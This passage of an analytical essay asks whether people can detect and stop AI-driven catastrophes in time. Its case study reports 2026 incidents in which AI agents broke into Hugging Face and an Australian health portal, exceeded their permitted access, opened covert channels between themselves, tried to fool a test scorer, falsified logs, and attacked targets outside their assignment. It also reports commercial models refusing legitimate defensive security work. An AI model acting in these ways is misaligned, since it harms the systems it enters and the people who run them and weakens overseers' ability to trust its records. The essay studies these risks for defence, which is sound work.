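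More limited measurements would still help. To measure a unilateral advantage, testers could give one system generous resources in an isolated copy of a real network and see how far it got against the best available defenders. To measure a coordination advantage, they could check whether AI monitors reported other agents when silence would benefit both the monitor and the agent. Engineers could test how long hospitals and power grids would run with their AI switched off, and how long a data centre would run without its staff. For correlated failures, testers could measure how quickly people contained several agents at once, and compare that with how many such agents society could withstand.

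A misaligned system might deliberately do badly in such tests, so the results would give only a lower bound on its abilities. Defenders would also have to repeat the tests for each new model. If a system lost by a wide margin even after testers had trained it specifically to win, that would be good evidence that it had no unilateral advantage. A narrow loss would be much less reassuring, because the system's successor might arrive within months.

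## Whether a prepared attack can be noticed before it is launched

Even a decisive attack takes preparation. A blackout that happens in one second may follow months of breaking into power companies, and a deliberate pandemic would follow months of laboratory work. Defenders might notice these preparations, even though they cannot respond in time to the attack itself.

### Starting the clock earlier

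A precursor is an observable step in the preparation of a harm, such as an order for dangerous DNA or a break-in at a power company that does no damage yet. If the clock starts at the first precursor, the detection-versus-escalation test becomes

detection time + decision time + response time < preparation time,

where detection time runs until somebody recognises the preparations for what they are.

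The attackers in the earlier example prepare for 200 days and then cause 1,000 units of damage at once. If their preparations can be noticed from day 0, authorities who need 20 days to decide and 25 to act will stop the attack as long as they notice by day 154.

The authorities can notice an attack only once the preparations produce something they can observe. If the attackers spend the first 120 days planning in a private flat and then begin to buy equipment, the authorities have 80 days instead of 200. They need 45 of those to decide and act, so they have to recognise the purchases within about five weeks.

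The attackers also choose when the preparation ends. If they learn that the police are watching them, they may strike early with whatever they have. If the damage they could do grows evenly over the 200 days, a clumsy raid on day 150 that leaves them free to act could trigger an attack that does 750 of the 1,000 units of damage the raid was meant to prevent. A good response therefore takes away the attackers' means before they know they have been noticed.

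### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has used a version of this test for decades. It estimates the conversion time of each kind of nuclear material, meaning how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. It then sets a timeliness goal, which is the longest time that should pass between a state's diverting the material and inspectors' detecting it. The agency's Safeguards Glossary gives these figures:

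| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors have to check most often where a state is closest to a bomb. But the inspection goal for metal is too slow to pass the test. A state that took the metal just after an inspection could have bomb parts within ten days, and inspectors who met their goal might not find out for another three weeks. The conversion time doesn't include assembling the weapon, so the delay between a finished weapon and its detection would be a little shorter.

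The goals also cover only detection. Once a violation is detected, the IAEA's board has to decide whether the state has broken its obligations, and the United Nations Security Council has to decide what to do about it. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, three and a half years after an opposition group revealed secret Iranian nuclear sites in August 2002. That is longer than any of the conversion times in the table.

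Nuclear inspectors can count the material they guard, which few other defenders can do. If someone takes eight kilograms of plutonium from a store, a count can reveal the shortfall. This method works much less well for undeclared material. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s, and inspectors learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. For AI, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but counting would not reveal the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

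### Why warnings fail

Even when preparations leave traces, attackers may hide them, the traces may look like ordinary activity, or defenders may see them and do nothing. All three happened before Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, which the historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962).

The Japanese fleet that attacked Pearl Harbor crossed the North Pacific in radio silence, so American intelligence lost track of the aircraft carriers. But American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, including one from September that asked the consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. After the attack, this looked like a request for a list of targets, but at the time it seemed like routine spying because Japan was also collecting reports on ships in other ports.

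Wohlstetter calls evidence of the real danger "signals", and irrelevant or misleading evidence "noise". She thinks the Americans had plenty of signals but too much noise, much of it pointing to an attack somewhere else, such as Southeast Asia. The signals are easy to pick out afterwards, because by then everyone knows which danger was real.

The Americans also saw clear warnings and misread them. On 27 November, Washington warned its Pacific commanders that war might be near. The army commander in Hawaii thought the main danger was sabotage, so he had his planes parked close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, radar operators reported a large group of aircraft almost an hour before the first bombs fell. The officer on duty assumed they were American bombers he was expecting.

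In *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that sudden attacks usually succeed even though somebody on the victim's side has seen signs of them. Leaders wait for better information, or fear that mobilising will provoke the war they want to avoid. Earlier false alarms also make them slower to react. In the spring of 1973, Israel expected an attack and raised its readiness at considerable expense, but no attack came. In October, Israeli intelligence took Egypt's next build-up for an exercise, and Egypt and Syria attacked.

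We can't be sure that the spring alarm was false. If Egypt was ready to attack and Israel's preparations deterred it, the alarm worked but would still have looked like a mistake. Warnings that people act on therefore tend to damage the reputation of whoever gave them. Betts concluded that better intelligence would never be enough and that armies should plan to survive being surprised.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States government links to the Chinese state, is a more recent case with a better outcome so far. In February 2024, American security agencies and their foreign partners published an advisory about the group's break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The hackers had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. They mostly used real accounts and software already on the networks, so their activity looked like that of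 the staff who ran the systems.

The agencies judged that the group was getting into position to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war. They thought espionage was an unlikely motive because many of the targets had little worth stealing. China denied any involvement.

The defenders found the intruders before they launched an attack. But in some networks this took at least five years, and the defenders had that long only because no crisis gave the intruders a reason to attack. If a crisis had come in the third year, the defenders would have failed. Nobody can be certain that they have found every network the group entered.

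### The arithmetic of false alarms

Defenders could try to catch more plots by investigating anything suspicious, but real plots are rare, so most alarms would be false. If one case in 100,000 is a real plot, a screening system that catches 90 percent of plots and flags 1 percent of innocent cases will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real plot. Because it also misses some plots, only about one alarm in 1,100 will be real.

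The table compares some ways to improve the system. In the last row, every case that the first check flags goes through a second check that is equally accurate and fully independent.

| Screening system | Chance of catching a plot | False alarms per real plot | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Catches more plots | 99% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
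| Raises false alarms in 0.01% of cases | 90% | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| Two independent checks | 81% | 10 | 1 in 13 |

Cutting false alarms greatly raises the chance that an alarm signals a real plot, whereas catching more plots barely raises it. Adding the second check raises it nearly as much as cutting false alarms does, but misses more plots. The second check helps far less if the two checks are not independent. For example, a security researcher who downloads hacking tools and tests them on a company's network may set off both checks for the same innocent reason.

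False alarms also take time to investigate. If ten investigators can each clear one alarm a day, 1,000 alarms will keep them busy for 100 days, and a real plot will wait about 50 days on average before somebody looks at it. The attackers who began to buy equipment on day 120 left the authorities 80 days to respond. With a 50-day wait and 45 days to decide and act, the authorities would be 15 days late even if the first purchase had set off the alarm.

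Acting on every alarm may still be worthwhile if the harm is large enough. If each alarm leads to a precautionary shutdown that costs $1 million, acting on all of them costs about $1 billion. With a 90 percent chance of stopping the plot, that is worth paying if the plot would do more than about $1.1 billion in damage, and a decisive blow would do far more. But this assumes that people respond to the thousandth alarm as carefully as to the first, and Betts gives good reasons to think they won't.

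### The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues treat AI behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning of loss of control. Several AI agents behaved this way in 2026, and their developers and victims have published enough dates to measure how long people took to notice and respond.

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had not given these agents a way to communicate. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission, and around that time a team at OpenAI noticed both the communication and the internet access.

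On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the alarm to agents using an improvised message board and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired and secured the service, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders of the response to the outage did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

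The agents built a new message board on 8 July. On 11 July, a Saturday, they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, when an agent broke into another outside system that it later used as a base.

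METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

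The preparation lasted 60 days, counting from the first note. Somebody at OpenAI noticed after about two weeks, which left more than six weeks to decide and act. When the company responded in July, it began stopping the tests on the day of the alarm. It had enough time, but the people who saw the signs did not treat them as urgent or did not pass them to the people who could act.

In May, no agent was preparing to attack Hugging Face. The agents wanted files and test answers, and the plan to break into Hugging Face's servers took shape only between 8 and 11 July, so anyone looking for preparations for that attack would have had three days to find them. But OpenAI could have noticed in May that its control over its agents was generally weak, and fixing that would have been enough to prevent the attack.

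### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before the developer did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week. Hugging Face used a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security alerts, and several alerts taken together revealed the break-in. AI can therefore help with the problem that Wohlstetter described, but an AI attacker also makes more noise. Hugging Face had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, most of them from unsuccessful attempts.

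Hugging Face first used commercial AI models for this analysis, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally take days. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

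Hugging Face knew that an AI had attacked it but not whose AI it was. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data were affected. Two days later, an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were breaking into its research systems. This break-in was unrelated to how they had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July, investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them after the attack, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

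Each company had half of the evidence, and they worked out what had happened within a day of sharing it. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what they had done.

Shutting the model down took longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the model's family by 23 July. It ended all training and use of the model on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July, ten days after the alarm.

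### Eighty-four days in Australia

Another break-in went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and read non-public files. The government's systems did not detect it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found the break-in during a review of its agents' past behaviour that it began after people noticed the Hugging Face attack.

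OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. Documents that the government released in November show where the time went. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which summarises them, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. That is 55 days to detect it and another 29 to tell the victim. (By Australian time, the agent entered early on 19 June, which makes the total 83 days.)

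The warning then went to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency that runs Medicare confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, and the public heard on 24 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and said investigators would also examine why the government had not detected the breach itself.

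Some of this slowness was reasonable. The agency rated the impact as low, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patients' records. An official who believes that an intruder has read a few file names will not urgently alert the prime minister. But a prepared attack would look much the same at this stage, because an intruder still getting into position has good reason to avoid doing damage.

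Other developers have reported break-ins during tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Axios reports that Meta has disclosed a similar incident. A Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, describes a test in May in which Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies. The account is brief and second-hand, so the details may be unreliable.

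| Incident | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face: week of 13 July; OpenAI: 20 July | Hugging Face: 16 July; OpenAI: 21 July | 5 and 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI: by 12 August | Government: 10 September; public: 24 September | 84 and 98 days |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest |
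| Google's test (one weak source) | May | By late September | By late September | Under 5 months |

### From accidents to deliberate attacks

None of these agents was attempting a decisive attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It simulated the destructive commands instead of running them. The agents were also careless about being seen, and in early July they caused an outage that was bound to attract attention. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would avoid that, so the delays might be longer.

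METR found some early signs of concealment. The agents studied how to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records investigators examined contained small falsifications. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) describes these as easily noticed tests and adds that the agents wanted to deceive a scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Still, developers rely on such records to notice preparations for an attack, and an agent that learned to falsify them well could use the same skill to hide its preparations from people.

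Other evidence suggests that people could notice faster than they did. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards, and it claims that the monitoring on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. This is plausible, but METR and Redwood did not check it, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded evaluating how well safeguards work. Their investigators spent six days at the company and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes. Developers now also use AI to supervise other AI, and Bengio and colleagues warn in the Singapore Consensus that people may struggle to verify this supervision.

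We cannot work out the average time to detection from known cases, because nobody can count the break-ins that remain undiscovered. Suppose agents break into 100 systems on the same day, and defenders find half of the break-ins within 60 days and the rest over the following two years. An analyst who studied the known cases on day 60 would conclude that defenders always find a break-in within two months. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Better tracking would reveal more cases but would still miss an agent that left no trace.

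All of the known cases were also recoverable. Hugging Face rebuilt its servers, Australia took a website offline, and OpenAI switched off its model. Late detection did little harm because the people who eventually noticed could still act. The same delays before a seizure of control could have been fatal. If the preparation took 80 days, an 84-day delay in detection would mean that nobody noticed until after the attack had begun.

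OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agrees, but writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get. That would be true if the next generation of agents were both more dangerous and better at hiding, or if they were misaligned and patient enough to wait until they could win. An agent that is only waiting may take no visible step, which would leave defenders with nothing to respond to before it attacks.

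Companies can shorten some of these delays without new science. By September, OpenAI planned to publish incidents within six working days once they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation, according to news reports that an Australian official quoted in the released emails. Under the longer deadline, Australia would have heard about the Medicare break-in by the end of August. But these deadlines apply only once the company knows about an incident, and OpenAI took up to 55 days to find out.

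## Whether thresholds give warning before they are crossed

OpenAI took up to 55 days to find its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, but the break-in was a specific event that could be detected. Some harms have no attacker and no plan. A society might weaken for many years without any obvious change, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse. People could foresee the collapse only if the weakening left a measurable sign.

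### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk is a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor.

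Suppose a society can absorb any shock smaller than 100 units, and a shock of 40 units hits it every five years. If small harms from AI lower the limit by 5 units a year, the society survives the shocks in years 5 and 10, when its limit is 75 and 50. In year 15 the limit is 25, and another 40-unit shock destroys it. Anyone who judged the society's resilience only by whether it survived would have thought it as resilient in year 10 as in year 5.

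Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. People can no longer tell real news from fabrications, criminals break into household devices, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots follow, governments cannot coordinate repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

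The scenario illustrates her hypothesis poorly because its trigger is so large. Blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier harms mattered.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but societies recovered from it, so it provides little evidence about whether a collapse would be permanent.

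### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human work. A state funded by income tax needs productive citizens, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did this work, states would have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare such states to those funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

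Prosperity could hide people's loss of influence over the economy. Workers have received about 60 percent of America's national income for over a century. If that share drifted towards zero, people might still live comfortably on dividends or government payments while the economy grew quickly. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people have plenty of money but less and less economic influence. It could later become absolute if AI companies outbid people for land and energy and many could no longer afford basic needs.

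Some remedies could make things worse. Taxing AI companies and giving the money to citizens protects citizens' incomes, but it also makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts consider only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or their privacy may organise, strike and vote for change, which could slow or reverse the process. He also thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives, an event he calls a "social singularity". Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect it to weaken, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on influencing politicians and the public, and a state with automated police can stop protests early.

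Both sides could be right at different times, because resistance would probably work while the economy still needs workers who can strike, but might not work later. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish handing decisions to AI from permanent disempowerment. People may still be able to overrule the systems, replace them or change the institutions that use them. The loss becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to reverse it.

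### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that people planning to prevent a takeover should ask when they will lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which he calls the point of no return, rather than when AI will take control. That point may come long before AI holds any obvious power.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, AI systems are still weak and narrow, but they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow their development. In another, persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments will not take the danger seriously. He adds that people may lose their influence gradually over several years, or may already be losing it.

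This changes the deadline in the detection-versus-escalation test. A remedy has to take effect before the point of no return, even if the harm doesn't become intolerable until ten years later. If the first visible harm appears after that point, any response to it will come too late.

Economic growth may not give warning of a threshold either. In a companion essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that AI could gain decisive political influence before it speeds up the world economy. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs but could still advise a political faction. As a historical comparison, he notes that European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but world economic growth picked up only around 1850.

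Kokotajlo says these arguments are not conclusive and that growth could also accelerate first. The comparison supports his claim that economic output is a bad indicator, but it doesn't rule out other warning signs. People in the Americas could see the ships and soldiers long before anyone could have measured a change in world output.

A point of no return also depends on what people are able to do. A canoeist drifting towards a waterfall reaches the point of no return sooner with a paddle than with a motor, so measuring the speed of the river is not enough to locate that point. Likewise, nobody can locate society's point of no return by measuring AI alone.

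### Why systems slow down near a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have spent decades looking for signs that a system is close to an abrupt change. A standard example is a shallow lake, where water plants keep the water clear and clear water lets in the light that the plants need. As fertiliser washes in from farms, the lake can stay clear for years and then suddenly turn murky. Because the plants cannot grow in murky water, they return only after the fertiliser falls far below its level just before the change.

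In a 2009 review in *Nature*, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues described a symptom that many such systems share. As they approach a tipping point, they take longer to recover from small disturbances. This is called critical slowing down, and the simplest model of it is

dx/dt = μ − x².

Here x is the state of the system, and μ stands for outside conditions, which get worse as μ falls. When μ is positive, the system can rest at x = √μ. If a small disturbance ε pushes it away from there, the disturbance changes at the rate

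dε/dt = μ − (√μ + ε)² = −2√μ ε − ε².

For a small disturbance, ε² is negligible, so the disturbance shrinks at a rate of 2√μ. This recovery rate falls to zero as μ does. Once μ is negative, the system has no resting point and x keeps falling.

In practice, small random disturbances hit a system all the time. If it recovers slowly, each observation resembles the one before, because the effects of earlier disturbances have not worn off. The correlation between observations one time unit apart is e^(−2√μ). The fluctuations also grow, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. The table gives their variance relative to its value at μ = 1.

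| Conditions μ | Recovery rate | Time to recover halfway | Correlation between successive observations | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.73 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 3.47 | 0.82 | 10 |

This signal is appealing because an observer could use it without knowing where the tipping point lies, but its clearest signs come late. When μ has fallen three quarters of the way to zero, the recovery rate has only halved. By the time the correlation reaches 0.82, μ has fallen 99 percent of the way to zero.

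Some real systems behave as the theory predicts. *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) examined records of eight ancient climate shifts and found that successive observations became more alike before the shifts. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete, but the food web was already reorganising by then.

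### When the signal fails

A large enough shock can tip a system that shows no sign of slowing down. In the model, when μ is 1, the system rests at x = 1 and recovers quickly from small disturbances. But if one shock pushes x below −1, the system never returns to x = 1. Earlier observations would not have predicted the shock.

*Tipping points* (2010), by the climate scientists Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen, examined the abrupt warmings recorded in Greenland ice during the last ice age. If the climate had been approaching a tipping point, both the variance and the autocorrelation (how closely each value resembles the one before it) should have risen before each warming. Ditlevsen and Johnsen did not find this pattern. They concluded that random fluctuations had caused the warmings and that they could hardly have been predicted.

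*Quantifying limits to detection of early warning for critical transitions* (2012), by the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings, showed that common warning statistics can miss real transitions and raise false alarms when there are few observations. Suppose the correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.37, and an analyst compares 20 yearly observations from before the rise with 20 from after it. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.3 between two such samples, larger than the real rise of 0.23. The analyst would need about 140 observations from each period for the real rise to be twice the typical chance difference.

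*Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows that studying only systems that collapsed can also create false confidence in warning signals. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that sometimes collapsed purely by chance, then looked only at the ones that did. Many seemed to show warning signals, although no tipping point was approaching. Studies of famous past collapses, including the one by Dakos and colleagues, may therefore make the signals look more reliable than they are. The lake experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose the lake before it changed, but it tested the signals in only one lake.

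Slowing down can also precede a smooth change that people could easily reverse, so it doesn't always mean that a system will collapse. A system may also collapse without slowing down first.

### Looking for a signal in societies that use AI

Nobody seems to have measured critical slowing down in a society's dependence on AI. Kasirzadeh treats critics' objection that accumulating harms would be too complicated to track as a reason to build better monitoring. She proposes separate bodies for different sectors that would share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she leaves open which signals would show that a threshold was near.

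Kulveit and colleagues suggest more specific measurements, such as AI's share of national income, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws, which might show whether people can still understand them. They also call for early warnings of harmful feedback between the economy, culture and the state, but leave the location of any tipping point to future research.

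Most of these figures measure how much people depend on AI, not how quickly they could recover without it. If workers' share of income fell from 60 to 50 percent, people could see the decline but wouldn't know whether the dangerous level was 40 percent or 10.

The ecological method would be hard to apply directly to an economy. Many economic statistics appear only once a quarter, so 140 observations would take 35 years to collect. The theory also assumes that conditions change slowly compared with the system's recovery, but companies may adopt several new generations of AI before an economy recovers from one recession.

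Unlike lakes, people react to warnings. Jedlička gives the example of a healthy bank that fails because its customers wrongly believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. A public warning that society was close to a tipping point could likewise change the outcome it predicted, either by setting off a similar panic or by persuading people to repair the weakness.

Small deliberate disturbances may be more useful than national statistics. A hospital could switch off its AI scheduling system for an hour every month and measure how long the wards took to return to normal. If recovery took four hours in the first year, six in the second and eleven in the third, managers would have evidence of a growing weakness even if patients had noticed nothing. They could then train staff or restore paper records before a real failure.

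This exercise would cover only part of the problem. A hospital that loses its AI system can borrow staff from another, but not if both lose the same system at once. The exercise would also show only whether people can work without AI, not whether they can make a government or a company give it up. Finding that out would require observing real attempts to overrule or replace an AI system.

### Thresholds that somebody has measured

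AI companies use the term "capability threshold" for a level of ability at which a company has promised to add safeguards. This kind of threshold is much easier to watch because someone defined it in writing and designed tests for it.

OpenAI sorts its models by the cyberattacks they could carry out. In the 2025 version of its rules, "High" includes models that could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" includes those that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated that model as High from 5 February 2026 as a precaution. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, about seven months after OpenAI began treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

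Independent tests also found rapid progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026. It reported that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. It also estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.2 months, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need.

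The authorities can use a doubling time like this to work out how much warning an alarm would give. If they set the alarm at a quarter of the dangerous level, it would go off two doublings early, or 8.4 months at this rate. An alarm at a sixteenth would give them nearly 17 months. Even that would be too short for a hospital that needs two years to replace its old machines.

The seven months between OpenAI's two levels are a weaker guide, because OpenAI applied the High level as a precaution and may have done so early. Outsiders also had less than seven months to prepare for Astra. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning and two days after confirming the Critical level. It limited the danger by giving only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

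Serious trouble also came before the official threshold was reached. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before OpenAI had classed any model as Critical. People choose where to set a capability threshold, so a model just below it may be almost as dangerous as one just above it.

The Institute has since tested behaviour as well as ability. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports on trials of an early version of Astra. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software that the victim gets from somebody else. Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

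This increase is worrying, and regular testing can catch changes like it. But the Institute ran the trials in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so 29.2 percent is not an estimate of how often the public version would do this. The real rate could be lower because of the safeguards, and it could also differ if the model recognised the simulation. Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities as "jagged", meaning a model may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at easier ones. A good result on one set of cyber tasks is therefore weak evidence about a different kind of attack.

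Even a perfect capability test would miss the harms that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe, because it measures the model and not the society that uses it. A model could stay the same for ten years while hospitals, banks and ministries lost the ability to work without it. For gradual loss of control, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* therefore places much of the risk management after release, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

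Governments could still use the same method. Nobody knows where the tipping point for dependence lies, but a regulator could require every hospital to show once a year that it can run for three days without AI. The three-day figure would be as much a judgement as OpenAI's thresholds, and inspectors could check just as easily whether hospitals met it.

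## What limits and repairs the damage when nobody saw it coming

A hospital that can run for three days without AI is protected even if nobody expected its AI to fail. In the three-factor formula, standing defences like this lower the chance that a catastrophe becomes global. They matter most in a single, sudden catastrophe, which leaves no time to respond.

### Six standing defences

The table shows what each defence does when an attack suddenly disables the AI systems that a country's hospitals use.

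| Defence | First seconds | Following days |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of systems | Keeps the failure inside one network or region | Leaves working hospitals that can take patients |
| Diversity of suppliers | Hospitals with other suppliers keep working | Affected hospitals can switch, if another supplier has room |
| Automatic cut-offs | Disconnect a failing part before it damages the rest | Undamaged equipment can restart sooner, once somebody reconnects it |
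| Manual fallback | Does little, unless staff are already doing the task by hand | Keeps essential work going slowly, until staff are exhausted |
| Stockpiles | Batteries take over at once, but other stocks do nothing yet | Fuel, medicine and spare parts last until they run out |
| Rehearsed restart | Does nothing | Shortens the outage |

Separation, diversity and cut-offs mostly determine how much fails, while the other three determine how long the failure lasts and how much people suffer. Suppose an attack disables 100 hospitals for ten days, for a loss of 1,000 hospital-days. If separation confines the attack to 20 hospitals, the loss falls to 200. A rehearsed restart that takes two days instead of ten then reduces it to 40, and staff who can do half the work by hand reduce it to 20.

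Each defence also has a cost. Hospitals on separate networks cannot easily share records, and using several suppliers means training staff on several systems. A cut-off acts only on the conditions its designers thought of. People forget how to do work that a machine normally does, so manual fallback needs regular practice. (Society would need the same skills if a government ever had to shut down AI infrastructure in an emergency.)

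Stockpiled medicine expires, and it is hard to say how much is enough. Gandhi and colleagues tried their framework on Australia and suggested that the country may need better stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies, but they had no agreed standard of adequate resilience to compare it with.

### The Iberian blackout

Two recent accidents show how such defences perform when there is no warning. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power in under 90 seconds. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, puts the number of people affected at 55 million. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated. It found that the blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association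 of European grid operators.

Many of Spain's power stations were helping to hold down the voltage. When one of them disconnected, the voltage rose, and devices that protect other stations from high voltage disconnected those too. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped and cut off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 more within the next two seconds. By 12:33:19, the Spanish and Portuguese grids were falling out of step with the rest of Europe. At 12:33:24, the last link to France stopped carrying power, 27 seconds after the transformer tripped.

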